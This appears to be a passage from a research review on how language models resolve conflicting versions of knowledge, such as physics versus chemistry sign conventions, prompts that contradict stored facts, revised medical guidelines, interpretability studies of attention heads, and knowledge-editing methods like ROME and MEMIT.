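Redefine requires the model to use the definition only once, immediately, whereas in a long derivation the model has to keep to the stated convention through many steps and in the final answer. On QFT-Bench, which tests such derivations, 12 of the 39 models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75 problems. Liu and colleagues sorted the remaining failures into four kinds, one of which they call strong-prior errors. In these, the model uses a familiar textbook sign, normalization or result instead of the one that the problem specified or that the model itself derived.

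Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that solved 94.7% of the problems, made such an error on a question about a Noether charge, the conserved quantity that goes with a symmetry of a theory. The size of this charge depends on how the transformation that expresses the symmetry is scaled. The problem fixed the scale by including a factor of 1/e, where e is the strength of the interaction. Kimi-K3 correctly derived

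N = Q/e + θeg/(8π²)

where N is the requested charge, Q and g are quantities that the problem defines from the electric and magnetic fields, and θ is a constant of the theory. It then multiplied the result by e, so that the first term would be the usual electric charge, and gave

eN = Q + θe²g/(8π²)

as its final answer. If e = 0.5, Q = 1 and g = 0, the requested charge is 2, but Kimi-K3's formula gives 1.

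Kimi-K3's working described the first expression as the literal result and the second as the one with "the conventional normalization", so the error did not come from losing or misreading the stated convention. Both terms of the final answer fit the usual normalization, so the answer does not mix the two conventions. It is correct under the usual normalization, but a physicist who used it in a calculation that follows the prompt's convention would be wrong by a factor of e.

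Strong-prior errors made up 23.4% of the failures among the higher-scoring half of the models and 13.4% among the rest, but the higher-scoring half returned to familiar conventions less often overall. These models got only about 5% of the answers wrong, so strong-prior errors affected roughly 1% of all their answers. The other half got about a third wrong, so strong-prior errors affected roughly 4% of theirs. Stronger models make fewer errors of every kind, but their conceptual errors have declined faster than their convention errors. A language model graded the answers and sorted the failures by kind. Physicists checked a sample of its grades, but not its labels for the kinds of error.

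Models fail in related ways in other sciences. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes tasks in which a familiar shortcut leads to the wrong numbers. The researchers calculated in advance what each shortcut would produce, and several models returned exactly those numbers. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations did so. One shortcut was to keep a sign convention after the direction it referred to had changed. Another was to use an approximation outside the range in which it holds. Tasks that required models to notice such a limit were the hardest, and models solved only 42% of them.

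Predicting the wrong numbers in advance gives better evidence than counting errors. An arithmetic slip could produce almost any number, so an answer that exactly matches the shortcut's result is strong evidence that the model used the shortcut. A researcher could test the first law the same way, because both possible hybrids give 140 J.

### When later text uses the old meaning

Real documents are usually less consistent than test prompts. An engineer may define work output as positive and then paste in a paragraph from a chemistry book that uses the opposite sign. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) examined how one later sentence can affect a model's use of a stated definition. The study used 870 ordered pairs of words and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an older open model with 14 billion parameters.

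Suppose the instruction is to read "letter" as "mouse", and the model then has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray …". Averaged over all the pairs, the probability of the redefined word ("letter" here) rose from about 0% to 59%, and that of the natural word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%, so the model was applying the definition. The researchers then inserted a sentence between the instruction and the sentence to be completed.

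After an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", adding a sentence that used the new meaning, such as "The letter eats crumbs", changed almost nothing. But adding an ordinary sentence, "The mouse eats crumbs", was enough to make "mouse" the preferred completion again. Goworek and Dubossarsky also gave the opposite instruction, to read "mouse" as "letter", and followed it with "The letter eats crumbs". The probabilities then came to resemble those produced by the first instruction. The same sentences had little effect when the prompt contained no redefinition.

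Some changes of this kind are not mistakes. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" leaves "mouse" with its usual meaning, so it is still a good name for what the cat chased. A reader who sees the document use the word normally has some reason to do the same. The reversal is harder to defend, because the model behaves as if it had been given the opposite instruction. The 870 pairs also come from only 30 words, and results from a single older model do not establish how current ones behave. But the experiment suggests a specific test for conventions, which is to state the physicist's sign for W, quote a chemist, and then ask for a value.

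Repeated examples may be more likely than a single sentence to make a model abandon a stated convention. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite work by Camassa and Shiller in which models saw repeated examples that contradicted an instruction, then stopped following the instruction and continued the pattern in the examples. General ability poorly predicted which models would do so. A long problem sheet whose heading specifies the physics convention but whose problems use chemistry notation would create the same situation.

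### When context overrides memory

There is much more evidence on what models do when a prompt contradicts a stored fact. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages with wrong ones and found that models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and models accepted it about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. When only a name changes, the rest of the passage still describes the original person or place, and the model can detect the mismatch. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used models from different years.

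In a more direct comparison, Fouilhé and colleagues contradicted stored facts in prompts to 31 open models, first with a single sentence and then with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. Every model was more likely to give the prompt's answer with the passage than with the single sentence, and the median increase in that answer's probability was 0.19. Length alone does not explain the increase. When the researchers inserted unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, agreement with the prompt rose greatly in one family of models but often fell in others.

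Jeripity Venkata tested five commercial and open models on 450 questions, most of them about films, books and similar works. The prompt included a false sentence, such as one that named the wrong director for a film. In one version, the model saw the sentence and the question together. In another, it first answered the question from memory and then saw the sentence. In a third, which used 100 questions, the prompt instructed the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

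| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

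Every model except DeepSeek V3 gave the false answer least often when told to use its own knowledge. When told to answer only from the document, with the same false sentences, every model gave the false answer essentially every time. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini could therefore use either source, depending on how the task was worded. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were much less able to ignore the document when told to.

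The false sentence overrode well-known facts less often than obscure ones, but mainly after the model had already answered from memory, and even then the difference was very small in Gemini. Jeripity Venkata measured how well known a fact was by its subject's Wikipedia page views. Two details complicate the comparison with the first column. The later prompt also contained the words "New source disagrees", which could make a model less likely to accept the false sentence. And DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer in about a quarter of these cases, so its low figures do not always mean that it repeated its answer from memory.

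A model can also appear to favor the prompt because it has no stored answer that conflicts with it. The five models had stored the correct answer to only 40–62% of the questions. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same problem in small models, some of which could not name the author of any book in the test. Larger models kept their stored answers more often, as in the Inverse Scaling Prize. Seventeen of the 31 models also kept their stored answers more often for countries that people write about more. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not, perhaps because even the rarest countries appeared often enough in its training data.

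Small changes in phrasing can matter as much as the factors above. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a plain question about a capital with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of … is" changed Qwen3-14B's rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. A claim that a model follows its prompt over its memory therefore means little without the exact prompt. Further training by developers had no consistent effect, as it made the instruction-following versions of the Ministral models rely more on memory but made the Qwen3 models rely on it less.

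Plausibility also matters, though the evidence is weaker. Some of the false sentences that Llama 4 Maverick rejected were absurd, including one that named an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Jeripity Venkata also cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge. A plausible contradiction in the prompt reduced its accuracy from 89% to 34%. As for repetition, Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models that saw 50 to 100 passages gave the memorized answer less than 4% of the time. With that many passages, the effect could come from both repetition and agreement among sources.

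There is good reason for a model to resist the claim that London is the capital of Poland, but not the instruction "count the work done by the gas as positive", because a definition cannot be false. A stated convention is closer to the instruction to answer only from the document, which the models followed almost perfectly. The high scores of the GPT models on Redefine are consistent with this. The similarity does not explain Kimi-K3's error, which came after a long derivation that followed the stated convention throughout.

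### Updating a clinical recommendation

A revised medical guideline is a harder case because the new version usually keeps parts of the old one. In an invented example, an old guideline recommends 10 mg of a drug for all adults, and the revision recommends 20 mg only for adults over 65. An answer of 20 mg for all adults would combine the new dose with the old patient group, which is a recommendation that neither guideline makes.

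Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 real changes between successive editions of clinical guidelines. They asked models for recommendations using prompts that contained both the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, only the old recommendation, or neither. Their main results are for prompts that contained both, so they measure what models do when they have the information they need. GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct and included every part of the revision.

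The small model Qwen3-4B gave answers closer to the wording of the new recommendation than a repeat of the old one would have been in 90.2% of cases. Its answers reflected the change 90.8% of the time and were clinically correct 80.2% of the time, but included the whole revision only 58.5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, scored 98.0%, 91.6% and 77.9% on these three measures. Larger models did better overall, but the gap between reflecting a change and including all of it narrowed little with size. Qwen3-4B had particular trouble when one recommendation replaced another outright, reflecting 94.5% of these changes but fully including only 41.1%.

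Qwen3-4B gave incomplete answers 41.5% of the time, but only 4.5% of its answers mixed old and new guidance, and 5.9% kept some outdated content. Common faults included leaving out a condition and stating a recommendation too strongly. Old guidance remained in answers most often when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation or the group of patients it applied to, and least often when the revision added something new.

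Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over the old recommendation. Hybrids fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but the share of complete answers hardly changed. Interference from the old recommendation and incomplete answers therefore seem to be separate problems.

Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 of them incomplete. They judged 61 of those 144 clinically incorrect as well, so an incomplete answer is not always dangerous. The clinicians graded somewhat more strictly than GPT-5, which had also helped to build the test. It is unclear how much of the old guidance came from the models' memory, because the prompt itself contained the old recommendation. A model could have produced a hybrid answer just by combining two passages in the prompt.

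### Stating an audience instead of a convention

Users often indicate a version indirectly, by describing the reader. A teacher who asks for an explanation of the atom "for 14-year-olds" probably wants Bohr's model or something like it, but the prompt does not name it. The language model has to infer which account suits that audience and then keep to it. None of the experiments above tests this, and a language model that follows explicit definitions may still fail at it.

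Bergamaschi and colleagues found plans that used British terms alongside American treatment criteria. An explanation for school pupils could likewise use simple words but mix the simplified account with the advanced one, for example by describing an electron that circles the nucleus inside a cloud of probability. Short sentences and familiar words are therefore weak evidence that a model has switched to the simplified account.

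Imitating a novice is harder, because the language model also has to leave out what the novice does not know. A language model prompted to answer as a pupil who has learned only Bohr's model should give the correct energy for hydrogen's lowest state and a fixed distance between the electron and the nucleus. But it should fail the follow-up question from McKagan's exam, which requires Schrödinger's model. A correct answer would show that the language model had used knowledge the pupil lacks.

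## Where in the network do competing versions meet?

Most of the experiments so far compared models' inputs with their answers, but others examine the layers in between. If a model has stored two versions of a fact, both could influence the computation from the start, or the second could appear only near the end, when one answer already leads. In the models researchers have examined, the timing seems to depend on the prompt. When the prompt favours neither version, the conflict becomes visible only in the last few layers, whereas a cue such as a year begins to separate the versions much earlier.

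### Reading the prediction layer by layer

With a technique called the logit lens, researchers take the conversion into probabilities that a transformer normally performs after its last layer and apply it to the state after an earlier one:

p_ℓ = softmax(U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, norm rescales it, and U is the weight matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The result, p_ℓ, is roughly the prediction the model would make if it had no further layers.

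In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou used the logit lens to study an intra-memory conflict they had created. They prepared short biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that differed only in the person's university or employer. They trained one copy of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers, on all the biographies and another copy on all but the second, conflicting ones. They then gave both copies prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

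They summarized each layer's prediction by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens have half each. Average entropy fell together in the two copies until layer 40, then kept falling towards 0 in the clean copy but rose towards 1 in the conflicted one. In three newer or larger models, entropy in the two copies also diverged near the final layers.

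The uncertainty is unsurprising, because the conflicted copy had learned two answers and the prompt gave no reason to prefer either. Its timing is more informative. Pham and colleagues infer from this that the network moves towards one answer early and that the competing knowledge affects the answer only in the final layers. But the logit lens shows only what the final conversion can decode. An earlier layer might carry both universities in a form that later layers still have to transform, and the researchers acknowledge that the technique is less reliable early in the network.

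The logit lens shows a similar pattern in context-memory conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues applied it to their prompts about false capitals and, at each layer, compared the probability of the capital the model had stored with that of the one given in the prompt. In every model family, the two probabilities separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

### Replacing part of the computation

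The logit lens shows when a preference becomes readable but not what causes it. To test causes, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace part of one run's internal activity with the corresponding part from another run. Suppose one biography of Niels Cavalli names university A, the other names university B, and the conflicted model answers B. The researchers give the same prompt to the clean model, which learned only A, and save the output of one layer's attention heads at the last token. They then rerun the conflicted model with the saved output inserted at the same layer and token. If the answer changes to A, that layer's attention output was enough to reverse it.

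Pham and colleagues did this for about 500 invented people per model, and for a similar number of facts about real subjects. They also replaced the outputs of the 30 heads that contributed most to answer B. The table gives the share of answers that changed from B to A. The single-layer results are for the layer that worked best.

| Model | One layer, invented people | One layer, real subjects | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real subjects |
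|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The best layer was always among the last few. Earlier layers may retrieve the two accounts and pass them on, so this result does not show that the model stores them in the last layers. The figures for GPT-2 XL are low partly because the 30 replaced attention heads are a small share of its 1,200. Replacing more heads changed more answers.

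Conflicts about real subjects were harder to reverse in every model. Pham and colleagues attribute this mainly to the names. They made up the universities and companies in the biographies from random words, so the models had no other associations with them, whereas real names appear in many contexts throughout a model's original training data. When the researchers excluded every head that contributed strongly to both answers, an average of 7 to 14 heads remained for an invented person but only 5 to 11 for a real subject. An intervention on real subjects therefore has fewer heads that favour only one answer.

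The design probably widened the gap. For invented people, the researchers checked only the first token of the answer, while for real subjects they compared the whole name. The clean model's original training data may also have contained either answer about real subjects, which would make the model less clean for them. The real conflicts were only partly natural, because the researchers replaced a fact in half of the texts about real subjects with an alternative and trained the models on the altered texts. A conflict that arises from thousands of textbooks over a full training run might be even harder to reverse.

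Pham and colleagues also looked for a single circuit, a fixed set of components that handles conflict whatever the subject. They selected the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts and replaced only their outputs. In Qwen3 4B, 24 heads met this criterion, and replacing their outputs reversed 51.5% of the answers about invented people but only 14.2% of those about real subjects. In GPT-2 XL, only five heads met it, and replacing their outputs reversed fewer than 5% of the answers in either group. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve each piece of knowledge and that the prompt determines which one has the stronger effect.

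They present this as a failure to find a shared circuit with a coarse method, and they intervened only on attention heads, not on the feed-forward blocks. However, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect several circuits. It compares the circuits that models use for different variants of the same task. Each variant's circuit also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. If one task can involve several mechanisms, two versions of the first law might compete through different heads in different questions.

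### Memory heads and context heads

Researchers have studied individual attention heads more closely in context-memory conflicts, where the prompt contradicts what the model has stored. In 2024 Jin and colleagues proposed that some heads in later layers ("memory heads") promote the stored information, while others ("context heads") promote the information in the prompt. If so, a developer could make a model follow its prompt by disabling the memory heads, or ignore a false prompt by disabling the context heads.

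Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can reverse when the prompt changes. They worked mainly with Gemma 2B and questions about capitals. Some prompts contradicted the stored capital in a single sentence, and others in a coherent passage with supporting detail. The researchers ranked heads by how much disabling each one raised the probability of the prompt's answer when the contradiction was a single sentence. The top four would all count as memory heads. With the coherent passage, disabling two of those four lowered the probability instead. For one of the two, the change went from an increase of 0.13 with the single sentence to a decrease of 0.17 with the passage.

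Disabling more heads did not always make the correct answer more likely. When the model read a coherent false passage, it assigned the correct capital a probability of 0.03. Disabling the most effective head raised this to 0.12 and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Later heads work on a state that earlier heads have changed, so disabling an early head can alter what later ones do.

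Li, Chen and Tong illustrate this with a simplified two-layer transformer. Its first head records which token came before each position, and its second head uses that record to repeat a word from the prompt. Without the record, the second head retrieves a stored fact instead. A researcher who classified both as context heads and disabled them would therefore also remove the stored fact.

Their method, JUICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), avoids this by measuring the heads before changing anything. The researchers first use a few examples to choose about five heads whose effect points the same way in every kind of prompt. They then run the model once without interference and save the outputs of those heads. In a second run on the same prompt, they add a multiple of each saved output:

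new output = output in the second run + α × saved output

A positive α strengthens what the head contributed in the first run, and a negative α counteracts it. In the two-layer example, a negative α cancels the first head's contribution, so the second head retrieves the stored fact. The negative α also subtracts the word that the second head would have repeated from the prompt and leaves the stored fact in place.

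Li, Chen and Tong report detailed results for three models on six kinds of facts. When a coherent passage supported a false answer, the models' average accuracy was 0.2–0.4%. An instruction to answer from memory raised it to 4–20%. JUICE raised it to 73–85%, compared with 53–74% for a version that ran the model only once. When nothing contradicted the models' memory, JUICE changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in two models and raised it by about six in the third. The researchers chose the heads using only questions about capitals, so the method carried over to other subjects, such as who wrote a given book. Applied in the other direction, it raised average accuracy from 35–45% to about 66% on tasks that require following the prompt.

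JUICE also worked on conflicts within memory. Pham and colleagues used it to strengthen the heads that supported answer A, excluding heads that supported both answers. This reversed 97–99.8% of the answers about invented people and 56–87% of those about real subjects. In all four models, JUICE reversed more answers about real subjects than any other method in their study. However, someone has to specify which answer to strengthen, so JUICE does not help a model work out which version a question calls for.

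The idea of context heads is still useful if it describes a head's net effect on a particular kind of prompt. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) scored each head from −1 (only promotes memory) to +1 (only promotes the context). They compared three small models with their instruction-tuned versions. In the original models, suppressing the five strongest context heads reduced the rate at which the model followed a false sentence by 31, 41 and 83 percentage points. Suppressing five random late heads had almost no effect.

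Instruction training left most of this arrangement in place. The same late heads remained important, and only two or three per model family switched from promoting one source to promoting the other. But the models followed a one-sentence falsehood much less often, 22–37% of the time instead of 65–87%, while still following a coherent false passage 88–99% of the time. Pandere and colleagues conclude that the training adjusted the strength of existing heads instead of building a new mechanism. Training can therefore greatly change which source a model follows without changing what the model has stored.

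### When the prompt contains a cue

The invented biographies included no indication of which version the models should choose. Conventions and dated rules usually do, so the selection can begin earlier. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They prompted four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with text such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct answer is Real Madrid, and then changed the year to 2020, which makes the correct answer Juventus.

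To find where the year matters, researchers blocked particular tokens from attending to it in a few layers at a time. In the early and middle layers, stopping the player's name from attending to the year hurt the prediction most. From the middle layers onward, blocking the last token's attention to the year hurt it more. The year therefore influences the answer both by changing the model's state at the name, which later attention heads read, and by affecting the last token directly. Most questions relied on both routes, in proportions that varied with the kind of fact.

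Niwa and colleagues then used activation patching to test how the year affects the model's state at the name. They inserted the state at "Ronaldo" from the 2020 prompt into the 2010 run. Juventus's score rose, Real Madrid's fell, and answers that were correct in other years hardly changed. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from other people and organizations, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect. So the state at the name seems to represent something like "Ronaldo in 2020", not simply Ronaldo plus a date.

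Some attention heads may specialize in this work. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identifies heads in Llama 2 and other models that help recall facts about a particular year but not facts that never change. Disabling these heads made the models worse at recalling the year-specific facts.

Niwa and colleagues kept only cases in which the model answered correctly for at least two years whose answers differed, so their results show how selection works when it succeeds but don't measure how often it succeeds. In Guan and colleagues' test of medical guidelines, GPT-5 rarely switched recommendations in the right year, which suggests that success with famous footballers may not extend to specialist knowledge.

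A name that refers to two things is a simpler case. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Georgia, which is both a country and a US state. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the internal representations of the two were mixed together at the start of the network but clearly separate by layer 8. The researchers gave the model each sentence twice and examined the second mention of the name, so that the model could use the whole sentence to identify which one was meant.

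Two meanings of a word can separate inside a model and then appear to merge again. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the states of words such as "bank" in sentences about money and about rivers, using three models with 117 million to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the median cosine distance, which is 0 when two states point in the same direction, was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late layers. Meanwhile, the predictions for the next word grew steadily further apart and differed most at the end. When the researchers swapped late states between two sentences, about 95% of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the sentence the state came from.

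The high figure for late exchanges is unsurprising because little computation remains between a late state and the prediction. Some of the sentences also put the clue after the ambiguous word, as in "The bank of the river was muddy". A model that reads from left to right cannot use "river" when it processes "bank", so part of the measured distance must come from other differences between the sentences. Even so, the result means that similar late states for the physicist's W and the chemist's W would not be enough to show that a model had merged the two conventions, because a small difference in a late state can still determine the sign.

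### Does the network mark a conflict or only weigh two answers?

A network could contain a distinct signal that a question has more than one answer. Later layers could use this signal to produce both answers or a question about which convention applies. Or the network might only compute a strength for each answer and produce the stronger one, without representing the disagreement itself.

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B questions along with a passage that either supported or contradicted its stored answer. They trained probes on the model's internal state just before it began to answer. One probe, which predicted whether the passage contradicted the stored answer, could not distinguish the two cases in the first layers. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8 and reached about 90% at layer 14.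 Another, which predicted whether the answer would follow the passage or the stored knowledge, was most accurate at layer 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source.

The probes cannot establish that order, because information may influence the computation before a simple classifier can read it. They also do not show that a separate conflict signal exists. If two answers are both active in the state, a probe can detect both even if the network never uses their presence as a sign of conflict. Some of the contradicting passages were ordinary texts with one name swapped, so the probe may have responded partly to the passage's incoherence.

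It is unclear how well such probes work on new material. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that probes trained on one collection of conflicting statements still worked on documents from a search system. Results for code are weaker. In *That's Deprecated!* (2025), Bae, Churchwell and colleagues told three Llama 3 models that a function they would normally use was deprecated, meaning programmers should no longer use it. They then trained probes on factual questions and tested them on the code. Accuracy was mostly close to the 50% expected from guessing. The highest accuracy was 80.65%, in the largest model, somewhere between layers 18 and 21.

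Bae and colleagues describe this as detecting a knowledge conflict, but every prompt in the test contained one. The probe instead predicted whether the answer would follow the prompt or the model's stored knowledge, as Zhao's second probe did. The 80.65% figure is also the best result across several layers and models, so it overstates what someone would get by choosing a layer in advance. When the prompt named a replacement function, the largest model was more likely than the smaller ones to use both the old and new functions in the same program.

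Better evidence for a marker comes from questions that leave out a time or place. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared such questions with clear ones in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes distinguished the two with 91–97% accuracy, and a few neurons carried much of the information. When the researchers changed the activity of those neurons on ambiguous questions that the models had previously answered outright, the answers shifted towards refusals and requests for clarification.

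A user who asks for W without naming a convention writes a question without a date, so this result is directly relevant. But a clear question usually contains a year or a place name that the ambiguous one lacks, and the probe may have detected only those words. The intervention is also hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues calculated the change by comparing questions that a model had declined to answer with clear questions, so it may have produced a general tendency to decline. Still, the models had often answered ambiguous questions directly even though their internal states distinguished those questions from clear ones. If that distinction does reflect ambiguity, the models did not use this information when they answered.

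A network can have several active answers without a conflict between them. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers, such as a request for three cities in a country. At each step, the middle and later layers raise the scores of all the correct cities. Later layers also lower the scores of cities the model has already listed, and the final layers mainly raise the scores of those it has not. The network therefore appears to handle several answers at once without a special mechanism for detecting conflict.

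Measuring intra-memory conflict from a model's outputs, as is usual, does not settle the question either. Augenstein describes using semantic entropy, in which researchers sample many answers, group those with the same meaning and calculate how evenly the answers spread across the groups. A model that has learned two conventions can get the same score as one that is guessing between two values. Augenstein calls for new measures. One possible test would compare questions about W with questions about a fact the model does not know, matched so that the two leading answers have equal probabilities. If a probe could still distinguish the two kinds of question on new topics, that would be evidence that the model represents more than the strengths of the answers.

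### From single facts to rules

Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and nearly all of the experiments concern single facts. A convention, however, is a rule that has to affect many answers consistently. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) come closer to testing a convention in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, which studies an arithmetic rule. They showed models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3, where the answer that fits the examples is 7.

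After 16 examples, Gemma 2 9B followed their pattern on 86% of such problems. Ye, Jia and Ren then replaced the outputs of six late attention heads with outputs from a run whose examples showed ordinary addition, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. They propose that the earlier layers compute the usual sum, another group of heads detects the extra 1 in the examples, and the six late heads retrieve this information and add the 1.

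When the researchers added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones to a prompt that only asked the model to repeat a number, the model's scores shifted towards the next number up. The heads therefore carry an operation, adding one, rather than a particular answer. Ye, Jia and Ren found that models reuse this mechanism when adding in base 8, where 5 + 4 is written 11. Base 8 is a convention, since it changes how people write a number without changing the number. A model might handle an unfamiliar sign convention similarly, by computing the usual value of W and reversing its sign in a late layer. But the model in this experiment got the rule from examples in the prompt, whereas a model has learned both conventions for the first law from its training data.

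No one has tested whether these mechanisms extend to a stored system of conventions. The first law of thermodynamics would be a practical first test. A researcher could run a model on a question that mentions chemistry, save its internal state at that word, and insert that state at the word "physics" in an otherwise identical question. Separate prompts would ask for the formula and the value of W, so that the model could not base one answer on the other. If the same replacement changed both answers, the model would probably have a shared representation of the convention. If it changed the formula but not the sign of W, the model would be choosing each part separately, and could combine the chemistry formula with the physics sign.

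## Can training replace one version with another?

A prompt can set which convention a model uses in one conversation. A developer who wants the chemist's sign for W in every conversation, or this year's guideline instead of last year's, has to change the weights. If the model then gives the new answer, training may have erased the old version, left it in the weights but made it harder to reach, or taught the model when each version applies. Experienced scientists still hesitate over naive ideas they gave up long ago, so correct answers alone are weak evidence that an old version is gone.

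Whether training should replace one version with another depends on the kind of disagreement. If one version is simply an error, nobody needs the model to keep it. But a doctor reading an old patient record may want to know what the guideline recommended at the time, and a model that learns the chemist's sign convention still needs the physicist's to follow a physics textbook.

### Editing one fact

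Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact. Researchers usually write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Marie Curie", "discovered" and "radium", and replace the object, for example with "krypton". *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) lists the usual requirements. The model should give the new answer (reliability), still give it when the question is reworded (generality) and keep its answers to unrelated questions (locality).

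The best-known editing methods are ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, and its successor MEMIT. Both treat a feed-forward block as a lookup table, in which the pattern of activity for a subject (the key) retrieves information about that subject (the value). To decide which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues took about a thousand facts that a model knew and scrambled its input for each subject's name. They then restored the internal states one at a time and averaged the results to find where restoring a state did most to bring back the right answer. ROME uses the same layer for every edit to that model. To edit the fact about Curie, it records the key k that this layer receives at the last token of "Marie Curie", and searches for a value v* that would make the model answer "krypton". Finally, it changes one of the layer's weight matrices, M, so that k retrieves v*. In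 simplified form, the change is

M_new = M + (v* − Mk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying M_new by k gives Mk + (v* − Mk) = v*. If another subject's key is at right angles to k, the added term is zero and the output for that subject stays the same. Real keys overlap, so ROME adds a correction estimated from many other keys. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

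The first law shows why editing individual facts is a poor way to change a convention. Suppose a model uses the physicist's version, and a developer changes the sign of W for an expanding gas from positive to negative. The model now gives W = −40 J but still uses the formula ΔU = Q − W, so it produces the 140 J hybrid. The developer would also have to edit the formula, the expression for work at constant pressure (PΔV becomes −PΔV) and every other equation that contains W. Even if all these edits succeeded, the model might no longer be able to help a physicist.

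### Do edits reach implied facts?

Editing one fact in a model can require changes to its answers about related facts, which researchers call ripple effects. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains RippleEdits, a standard test for these effects, using the musician Prince as an example. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should give the new sibling's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. It should also name the new sibling when a question refers to Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records or by his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

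Recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Even when an edit succeeded, the models scored only 0.33 and 0.50 on its logical consequences, but these scores cover just nine and eight edits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) introduces a method that adjusts linked facts together. On 200 questions that require chains of two to four reasoning steps, it scored 9.4% higher than the best earlier method, and its advantage was largest on the longest chains. However, the researchers specified which other facts on each chain had to change. A developer could similarly list the formula and the sign of W as linked edits, but this would protect only the equations on the list.

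Edits may spread poorly because they cover up the old fact instead of replacing it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a single change that would undo many unrelated edits. They edited thousands of facts in three models with ROME and MEMIT, then trained a mask that sets a small share of the edited weights to zero, the same ones for every fact. They tested the mask on edits it had not been trained on.

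Without the mask, the edited models almost never preferred the original answer to the new one. With it, they preferred the original in 68–82% of the unseen ROME edits and 70–78% of the unseen MEMIT edits. In 60–78% of cases, the model's top prediction returned to what it had been before the edit. One mask could hardly contain the original answers to so many questions, so most of those answers must have survived elsewhere in the network. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, which later attention heads follow instead of retrieving the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, ROME gave the new answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas the original answers had averaged 0.045 before editing.

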